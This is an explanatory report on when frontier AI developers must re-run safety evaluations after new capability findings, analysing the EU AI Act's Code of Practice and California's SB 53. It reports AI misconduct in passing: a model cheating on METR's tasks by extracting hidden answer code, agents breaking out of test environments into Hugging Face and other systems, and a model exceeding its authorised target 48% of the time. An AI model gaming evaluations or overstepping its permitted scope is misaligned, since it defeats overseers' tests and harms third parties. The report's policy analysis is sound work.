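# When must AI developers repeat safety evaluations after new capability findings?

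## How a finished safety evaluation can stop being valid

A safety evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or carrying out AI research without people. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, run these tests before release, often alongside outside testers and government institutes. They use the results to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. The model then stays in use for months, while people keep learning what it can do.

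A *capability finding* is new evidence that a model can do something its last safety evaluation did not show, whether or not the model has changed. *Re-evaluation* means repeating all or part of that evaluation after such a finding. Lawmakers have only begun to settle when a finding obliges an AI developer to re-evaluate, but regulators of dams, nuclear plants and medicines have dealt with versions of the same question for decades.

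### What a test result covers

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work involved. METR is a research organisation that tests how well models handle long tasks on their own. Its staff first connect the model to a scaffold (or harness), the software that gives the model tools and returns the result of each step. They use a small set of practice tasks to pick the scaffold that suits the model and to fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then do about a thousand runs on a larger set of tasks, with six attempts at each task and limits on time and tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Reviewers look for cheating and check whether the model had enough tokens to finish. The process takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not manage to evaluate every notable model.

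A safety evaluation score applies to one version of a model, tested with one kind of *elicitation* and one set of *affordances*. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do. It includes prompts, tools, fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) and *inference compute* (the computing power a model uses while it answers or acts). Affordances are what the model can act with, such as tools, internet access or permissions. If a model fails a hacking task in a sealed test environment, that result is little evidence of what it would do with a browser and a week to work.

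Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act commit to elicitation that matches both the likely misusers and the model's expected use. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, reviewed what eight developers had reported about their elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their methods, in uneven detail. The other five mentioned none, so readers cannot tell what their scores cover.

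Developers use the scores to judge whether a model has reached a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy or a rule requires stronger safeguards. In the EU, they also include this judgement in a Model Report, where they justify to the European Commission's AI Office why the risks are acceptable. Developers must submit the report before release and update it as risks change, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They often argue that lighter safeguards are enough because the model scored well below the threshold. A later score close to the threshold invalidates that argument, even if the first evaluation was done correctly.

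### Where new findings come from

A new capability finding can arise in five ways: someone changes the model, someone gives it new tools or more inference compute, someone measures the same model better, a similar model shows the ability, or an incident reveals it.

A safety evaluation most clearly stops being valid when the model changes, though the model may keep the same name. Anthropic gave the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) two successive checkpoints, or saved versions, of its model Claude Mythos Preview. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the newer checkpoint was the first model to solve both of AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. Testing only the older checkpoint could not have revealed this capability.

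A rough measure of how far a model has advanced between versions is *effective compute*, which is the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better algorithms. It leaves out what happens after training. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) considers two models with equal effective training compute, one of which has a faster-growing budget of tokens to spend on each problem. The two models may perform differently even though this measure rates them as equal.

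Researchers noticed early how much this omission could matter. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed post-training enhancements: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among many answers, and fine-tuning on better data. It compared them by "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times as much training compute a plain model would need to match the enhanced model's score. Most enhancements had a gain above 5 and some above 20, while the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. One small model with a calculator, a search engine and a calendar beat GPT-3 on questions of fact, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train.

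Those multiples are rough and describe 2023 models. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers, and the multiple comes out very large wherever extra training helps little. Their advice has held up better than the numbers. Because many people can cheaply add enhancements after release, they suggested that protective measures start below the capability level known to be hazardous, leaving a "safety buffer" for later enhancements.

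Changing only the harness can greatly change a current model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation built to measure how well a model learns without instructions. It is not a safety test, but it allows an unusually clean comparison of harnesses. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for OpenAI's new flagship model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. For the lower score, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. For the higher score, the harness kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. The two scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings, but that explains almost none of the gap, because the scores were 62.7% and 98.6% when both harnesses used the maximum setting, and 17.5% and 98.0% when both used the "low"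 setting.

The second harness got the better result and cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. On games that both harnesses solved, it used 49% fewer tokens. A developer that watched only for growing computing budgets would have missed this improvement.

OpenAI had already seen the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced that model's low score to a harness that discarded its reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own runs in September support the same conclusion.

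More inference compute can have a similar effect, especially when a model can check its own work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured this on hacking tasks using a *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes at a given success rate. At a success rate of 80%, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon of the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a score is still rising when the tokens run out, AISI treats it as a lower bound. An attacker would not need much money to exceed the testers' budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security firm Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget passed 10 million tokens, and runs with a limit of 50 million cost about $10 each on average. As tokens get cheaper, more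 people can afford to use abilities that were too expensive at release, even if nothing else changes.

The gains from larger token budgets are uneven, however. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, scores rose by about 12 percentage points, though they used only 12 problems and results varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, a cap more than 600 times the usual budget raised scores by 0.3 points. So a developer can't apply a standard correction to its old scores. It has to look at how scores for the ability in question change with the token budget.

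Sometimes an evaluation's result changes only because the measurement does. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task at which the model would succeed half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were excluded (95% interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

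METR did not consider any of the three robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the general trend in AI capabilities. That judgment may well have been right, but anyone who later asks whether new evidence overturns it has no reliable number to compare the evidence with.

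METR's method helps explain why the scoring matters so much. For each model it fits a curve, p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a task takes a person, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. β sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the horizon, the task length at which p is one half. The suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so a handful of long tasks largely determine h for a strong model.

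In March, METR (2026) showed how much reasonable choices of analysis can change the estimated time horizon, h. Correcting a statistical mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Leaving out public tasks reduced the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR altered the data so that the model never failed a task of under 15 minutes, its horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better, because the fitted curve could then fall more steeply. These changes all lowered the estimate, whereas a capability finding raises it, but a better test can move it either way. A better test can also narrow the range of uncertainty. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

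Evidence about one model is also relevant to related models, and testers already rely on this when the evidence is reassuring. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk step partly because it had earlier cleared further small improvements on GPT-5, and it saw no "risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". The EU Code similarly lets a company forgo external evaluators for a model already proven comparably safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary.

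If developers can apply a reassuring result from one model to the next, they should apply an alarming one too. In May 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, from rival companies, had both far exceeded its trend for hacking ability, and it could not yet tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a new trend. A third company with a model of about the same strength would have had good reason to recheck its own results, but not proof that they were no longer valid. Even within the general upward trend, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

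Incidents can reveal behaviour that earlier evaluations did not test for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The incident led to a new measurement of a model that had already been through its evaluations. Because the result reflects a model's tendencies as much as its capabilities, rules that cover only capability don't clearly apply to it.

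### Change and new knowledge

Some of these findings follow a change the developer makes, such as fine-tuning the model, giving it internet access or raising the token limit. Others come from learning something new about a model that hasn't changed. A *trigger* is the event, measurement or date that starts a duty to re-evaluate. It can be of either kind, and which kind a rule uses matters a great deal.

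A duty to repeat evaluations when a model changes is easy to run. The developer knows when it will ship a new version and can plan the tests beforehand, and a regulator can check the dates. But this duty doesn't cover a model that stays the same while people learn more about it. A duty triggered by new knowledge does cover that model, but someone has to watch for evidence and apply a *materiality test*, a rule for deciding whether a finding is important enough to count. Without that rule, every clever prompt posted on a forum would restart the work. A worse problem is that this duty can reward developers for not looking for evidence, since a developer that never tries a larger token budget won't discover whether it reveals capabilities that would require a new evaluation.

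New tools and extra inference compute can count as a change by the developer or as new information, depending on who introduces them. A developer that builds a better harness into its own product has made a change, but if an outsider builds it, the developer has only learned of it, even though the danger to a hospital's network may be the same. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls model evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle", but a company could fully accept that general language and still dispute what obliges it to test again at a particular time.

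### Four questions and a running example

Suppose a developer tests a model, finds that it solves 20% of a suite of hacking tasks, and releases it. Two months later, an outside team gives the same model a new set of tools, and its score rises to 45%.

The numbers are invented but plausible. AISI gave a similar example, in which a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, says its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 to 99.95%, compared with an official score of 30.16%, though this claim lacks outside verification.

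Here, as in every other case, the questions are what triggers a repeat evaluation, how much the developer must redo, what may continue in the meantime, and who decides.

If only changes by the developer trigger retesting, the company has no duty to retest unless it adopts the new tools itself. If new knowledge is the trigger, the 25-point gain may qualify once someone has ruled out chance variation and judged the gain material. A company that retests on a fixed schedule would eventually detect the gain if its testers use the new tools.

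That condition affects how much to redo. The original 20% was correct for the old tools, and repeating the identical test would achieve nothing because the result would be much the same. The narrowest useful response is to run the hacking suite with the new set-up. But tools that help a model keep track of a long attack may also help it with other long tasks, which would put the results for other dangers in doubt too. *Proportionality*, the principle that the amount of analysis should match the size of the risk and the burden of the work, is a reason not to redo everything.

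Re-evaluating a model after release, unlike testing it before release, leaves the public exposed to a possible danger while the tests are done. An *interim measure* is a restriction or pause that applies during re-evaluation, such as blocking some requests, lowering token limits or withdrawing the model. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, these measures will not affect copies that other people hold.

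Of those who might decide, the developer knows the model and its safeguards best but also loses the most from a pause. A regulator may have the authority to order a pause but may learn of the result late. The outside team has the evidence but cannot make anyone act on it.

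## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them but does not specify when they must repeat the evaluations. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 adds triggers, deadlines and rules on how much work to repeat.

### The legal duty and the voluntary Code

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Systemic risk is risk that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, could significantly affect the EU market, and can spread at scale. These providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. Recital 114, part of the Act's preamble, adds that they should assess risks continuously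 over a model's whole life. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties. Article 56 leaves the practical detail to codes of practice, whose measures for managing systemic risk must be proportionate to the risk.

The detail on re-evaluation is in the Safety and Security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted at the Commission's request. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that the Code is an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. In September 2026, the page listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta was not listed.

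Most of the 21 will never use the safety chapter, which applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. Signing reduces those providers' paperwork and gives them more legal certainty, but Samwald and colleagues note that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company that doesn't sign must still meet every obligation in Article 55 and prove its compliance in some other way. The Code's deadlines therefore don't bind Meta directly, though the Commission could reasonably use them as a benchmark when it judges what Meta does instead.

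### Light tests and monitoring

Signatories write a Framework, a document that describes how they assess and manage systemic risk. Under Measure 1.1, the Framework must describe and justify the "trigger points" at which they will run extra, lighter-touch evaluations. Under Measure 1.2, they run these evaluations throughout the model's life, before and after release. Samwald and colleagues suggest defining trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances.

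The developer chooses which of these trigger points to use. A company that tests only when training compute grows by a set amount will miss improvements that come from a better harness, such as GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3. The AI Office receives the unredacted Framework within five business days of its approval, so it can challenge a weak choice. However, the Code does not require a minimum set of trigger points.

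The light tests serve as a screen. They can be automated, so developers can repeat them often. If their results, an incident or other monitoring give cause for concern, the developer has to widen or deepen its assessment, or carry out a full one. But light tests need not meet the Code's standards for elicitation, so they may miss capabilities that appear only with better tools or more compute.

Measure 3.5 partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to monitor the model after release and gather information about what it can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. The Code's examples of monitoring methods include bug bounties, public leaderboards, and watching software repositories, known malware and online forums for patterns of use. Signatories must consider these methods but need not use them all.

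Signatories must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Outside evaluators, unlike the developer, have no reason to avoid findings that would lead to a retest. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and it can delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases. But it chooses the evaluators itself, using criteria it publishes.

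### Saying in advance what would change the conclusion

Measure 7.2 requires the developer's Model Report to include both the justification for accepting the model's risks and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold.

The justification depends on risk tiers, the Code's version of capability thresholds. Under Measure 4.1, tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The developer also needs a *safety margin* between measured capability and the threshold, to allow for error and later improvement. When deciding how large to make the margin, the developer must consider capability gains after the assessment, weak elicitation during testing, and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards.

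Developers can use Measure 7.2 to settle much of the materiality question before commercial pressure favors one answer. For example, a developer could write that its conclusion about hacking fails if anyone shows a score above 40% on a named suite, using any tools that cost less than a stated amount per run. If someone then reports a qualifying score of 41%, the developer doesn't have to debate whether it is important.

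But a developer could also write that its conclusion fails if "capabilities increase substantially", which leaves open how large an increase would count. The Code has no standard for how specific the conditions must be. Outsiders will often be unable to check them, since companies publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

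### Five grounds for an update

The central rule is Measure 7.6. Signatories must update the Model Report if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the justification for accepting the model's risks. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions that the developer listed under Measure 7.2 has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute.
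3. The model's use, or the way companies build it into AI systems, has changed or will change materially.
4. Serious incidents or near misses have occurred with the model or a similar one.
5. Developments have undermined the external validity of the evaluations (how well they predict behaviour outside the test), have materially improved evaluation methods, or suggest for other reasons that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

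This list covers both changes to the model and new knowledge about an unchanged model. If an outside researcher doubles a model's score with a better prompt, the developer is not exempt just because it has not changed the model, since the result suggests that its own assessment was inaccurate. A developer with credible evidence of a problem has to begin the update even if it is not yet certain that the problem is real.

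"Materially" is hard to interpret because the Code's glossary does not define it. A material change could be one that moves a model into a higher risk tier, one that uses up most of the safety margin, or one that would have led the developer to write a different report. Under the first and narrowest reading, a model's hacking score could rise for months without the developer updating anything, as long as the model stayed below the next tier. That reading is hard to reconcile with Measure 7.2, because the justification includes the safety margin. A finding that uses up the margin undermines the justification even if the model stays below the next tier.

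Measures 1.3 and 7.6 describe incidents differently. Measure 1.3, on when to reassess the Framework itself, counts an incident as grounds for reassessment only if it is likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable. The matching example in Measure 7.6, on when to update a model's report, omits this condition. Taken literally, it would give every signatory with a similar model grounds to update its report after one near miss at one company. A developer would answer that the examples only illustrate the general rule, so an incident elsewhere counts only if it weakens the developer's own case.

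The developer's answer is the more natural reading of the sentence, but the Code is clearly meant to let evidence carry over between companies. It defines a "similar model" as one that the signatory can assume, from public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. It also says it should be interpreted according to its purpose, with a focus on assessing and reducing risk. If a signatory has a comparable model and hears of a serious incident at a rival, it should at least check whether its own justification relied on the assumption that failed there.

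### How much the developer must redo

An updated Model Report must be based on a full assessment, which has four steps. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable, and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. The analysis, which takes the most resources, includes testing the model, working out how harm could occur, and estimating its probability and severity.

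The developer may skip repeating any earlier work that is "still appropriate" to the risks, but it must consider whether each old result still holds. That depends on why the new result differed. If a model did better at hacking because it had a tool that scans networks, its biology results probably still hold, but if it did better because its harness had better memory, those results are in doubt too. The updated report must also include a changelog that explains what changed and why.

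The Code's appendix on testing suggests allowing at least 20 business days for a full evaluation, for most risks and methods. This covers designing or adapting the tests, fixing their faults, running them and analysing the results. A developer that reuses its old tests with new tools could argue that it needs less time, since the figure is an example and much of the design work is done.

Appendix 2 contains a large exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model qualifies for a given risk if the developer foresees no materially different way it could cause harm, its scores on lightweight benchmarks are at most negligibly higher than the reference model's, and it has no known difference that would materially increase the risk. Small capability gains that do not materially raise the risk are acceptable. The developer then does not need independent external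 evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer is also exempt from the regular six-monthly updates.

A reference model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication. The developer must also know enough about the model and have no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. The allowance for older models avoids a rush of retrospective testing, but a series of comparisons may therefore start with a model that nobody assessed to the Code's standard.

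Because of such chains, a finding about one model can affect others. Suppose a developer releases a small model without outside testing because it scored no higher than last year's flagship. If someone then shows that the flagship can do far more than its tests showed, the comparison no longer justifies skipping outside testing. Once the flagship loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

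Six months is a long time when a flagship model can be out of date by then. But the allowance doesn't suspend Measure 7.6. The Code's definition of "similar model" includes both reference models and the models compared with them, so a serious incident with the flagship can also be grounds for updating the small model's report within a reasonable time.

### Deadlines, and what may continue in the meantime

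If a developer deliberately changes a model and puts the changed version on the market, it must finish the full assessment and update the report before release. For every other finding, it should complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for it, but the Code does not specify a number of days. After approving the update internally, the developer has five business days to give the AI Office access to it. Around a release, it may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the developer supplies a shorter interim report without delay.

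Unlike this open-ended deadline, the Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are fixed. A signatory has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. A signatory whose model breaks into a company's network should therefore tell the AI Office within five days, but no fixed period applies if a researcher shows that the model could break in and nobody has yet tried.

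Signatories must also send an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. They can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for each identified risk.

Even with the three exceptions, a fixed schedule is useful because it applies when a developer has decided that no finding so far was material. But the schedule does not follow risk, so it could make a company spend weeks reporting on a model that nobody has reason to worry about, occupying evaluators who could be testing something more dangerous. The exceptions address most of this problem.

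The exception for unchanged models may be too broad, however. If "changed" refers only to the model itself, the developer can skip the six-monthly update even when outsiders have discovered new abilities in the model. It would have to update only if it accepted that the discoveries were material under the main rule, and the six-monthly deadline is supposed to be a backstop for that judgement. If "changed" also covers what the developer knows about the model's capabilities, the exception is much narrower. The second reading fits the Code's purpose better, but the first is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

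Measure 4.2 determines whether a model can stay in use during a re-evaluation. Signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they have not determined this, or can foresee that they soon will be unable to, they must take appropriate measures before proceeding. They may have to restrict access to the model, withdraw it or recall it, add safeguards, and then assess the risks again.

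The Code doesn't specify what happens between the finding and the new decision. A cautious lawyer would argue that a company whose justification no longer holds has no valid determination, so it must restrict the model at once. A company would rather argue that the old determination stands until a new one replaces it. The reference to what a developer can foresee supports the cautious reading in serious cases. If early results point towards a risk tier, the developer can't wait for the last test run before limiting access.

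### Proportionality and precaution

Proportionality is a general principle of EU law that limits what EU institutions can demand. The Court of Justice stated the settled test in *Fedesa* (1990), a case about a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming. A measure must be suitable and necessary for achieving a legitimate aim, and if several measures are suitable, the institution must choose the least burdensome. The measure's disadvantages must also not be excessive compared with the aim. A developer could therefore use the principle to resist an order to repeat every safety evaluation after a narrow finding.

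Samwald and colleagues include the first two parts of this test in the Code's definition of "appropriate", which means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The comparison with the size of the risk comes from Recital (c) of the Code, under which the degree of scrutiny, especially the level of detail in documents and reports, should be proportionate to the risks at each point in the model's life. The same recital contains the permission not to repeat work that is still appropriate.

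Under this test, repeating an old evaluation with the old tools after a capability finding is not suitable, because it can't show whether the new tools make a difference. Repeating the entire assessment is not necessary if a week of hacking tests would answer the question. Costly expert trials may be excessive if the worst plausible outcome is a small increase in a minor risk, but not if it could be an attack on a power grid.

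Recital (g), by contrast, recognises the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying protective action. It applies this principle especially to systemic risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the available data. The only practical consequence it states is that developers should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks.

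The two principles conflict less than they seem to, because proportionality mainly concerns how much work to do for a risk of a given size, while precaution concerns how to treat a risk of unknown size. METR's widely differing estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon show why both are necessary. A developer that used the lowest figure because no one had proved the higher ones would be ignoring precaution. A proportionate response would be to run a better-designed test of long tasks, which would address the actual uncertainty, rather than rerun every evaluation.

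### When a changed model is still the same model

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 address whether a developer can avoid an update by renaming the next version of a model or by arguing that a modified copy is someone else's responsibility. Under the guidelines, everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run, the main phase of training, is part of the same model's lifecycle. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

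Few modifications come near that level. Davidson and colleagues found that even fine-tuning that makes a model much more capable usually needs only a tiny fraction of the original training compute. New tools and prompts need hardly any training. In nearly all such cases, the modifier takes on no duties under Article 55, and only the original developer must reassess the risk. This makes sense when the developer controls access to its model, but is less satisfactory when it has published the weights, because it may never learn what others have done with them.

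When a signatory to the Code assesses risk, "model" normally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the most widely used, and those with few or no safeguards. A finding about an internal version without safeguards is therefore evidence about the product customers use. But when a signatory compares models under Appendix 2, it must compare single versions, so it can't use a weak version of a reference model to make a strong version of another model look safe.

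### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how enforcement can escalate. Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand documents and other information. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, require corrective measures, and in serious cases restrict the model's availability in the EU. Fines under Article 101 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, sets the practical rules, including how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission selects independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

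The AI Office's power to evaluate models matters most here, because it lets the office test the model with the new tools and compare the result with the Model Report, instead of relying on the developer's own view of whether a finding was material. It is unclear whether the office has the staff and equipment to run such tests quickly, but it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

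So far the Commission has used only the mildest of these powers, the request for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, dates the first requests to 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported two days later that requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Many of the requests concerned copyright and training data. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55, on subjects including external evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq.

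The next requests came in response to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying in November that the AI Office had just sent specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She said the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*, the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessments since the incidents. If that report is right, the Commission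 has begun to ask about re-evaluation but has not yet ordered it.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

Any proceedings will have to address whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disagree. The Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure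 of risk assessment during internal research.

Even if the companies are right that the exemption covers the test in which a model escaped, they may still have to re-evaluate similar models already on sale. The escape is evidence about those models, and the duty to keep their assessments accurate applies regardless of where the evidence came from.

### The hacking example under EU rules

In the earlier example, a model scored 20% on a hacking suite before release and 45% two months later, when an outside team gave it new tools. Suppose its developer has signed the Code, set the model's next risk tier at 60%, and allowed a safety margin of 20 points. The developer's justification then held only for scores below 40%. The new score exceeds that limit, though it is 15 points below the tier, so the developer has to update its Model Report.

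If the tier were at 90%, the same finding would leave plenty of room, but the developer should still review how it chose its margin. It had assumed that later improvements would add no more than 20 points, and one set of tools has just added 25. Widening the margin to, say, 35 points would put the limit at 55%, so the conclusion would still hold, but with only 10 points to spare.

In the case that requires an update, the developer would rerun the hacking tests with the new tools and check whether its results on other long tasks still hold. With 20 business days for testing and five for notification, the AI Office might receive the new report after five weeks or more. People could use the model with the new tools during that time unless the developer restricted it. If the developer wanted to build the same tools into its own product, it would have to finish the assessment before release, so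 the public would face no added risk from that product during the tests.

The Act also strengthens the outside team's position. If the team builds products on the model, it counts as a downstream provider and can complain to the AI Office under Article 89 that the developer has failed to deal with a systemic risk. The AI Office does not have to agree, but a well-documented jump from 20% to 45% would give it a reason to ask for the developer's Model Report and, if the developer's response was inadequate, to run the tests itself.

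## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

The US has no federal law on frontier models, so developers are subject to state laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York finished amending its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law for large AI developers. The three statutes share most of their wording. Each requires developers to report on a model when they release it, but leaves them to decide most of what happens when someone learns more about the model afterwards.

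### What SB 53 requires after the first assessment

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts most of the duties on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping human control.

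A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Large developers must also review their frameworks at least once a year. If they materially change a framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

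Some reports go only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

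California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a maximum that lawmakers cut from $10 million late in the process, according to a legislative analysis. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a "large" developer's annual revenue, so some companies might find it cheaper to pay than to delay a product. But the penalty also applies when a large developer breaks its own framework, so a voluntary promise to re-evaluate becomes enforceable once the developer includes it in the framework.

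### Who decides what "substantially modified" means

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified" but requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer determines when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The same clause requires the framework to include "any criteria that trigger updates", but these are updates to the framework, and "any" suggests that a developer may have none. The clause does not require the developer to say when it will test a model again.

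A long round of extra training would count as a substantial modification under almost any definition, but a new harness is harder to classify. The act defines a frontier model by its training and treats combining a model with "other software" as something a customer might do. A developer could therefore argue that better tools don't modify the model, even if they double its score. It could also adopt a stricter definition based on what the model can do, under which a large enough gain from tools would require a new report.

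Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" to keep up with the technology, but this requirement does not cover the term "substantially modified".

### Findings about an unchanged model

If an outside researcher shows that a model can do far more than its report stated, and the developer has not changed the model, SB 53 does not require a new transparency report, because the developer is not deploying anything new. The yearly review covers the framework, and a developer could complete it without rerunning any tests. The quarterly summaries cover "any assessment" of internal use, so they would include a new assessment if the developer chose to do one.

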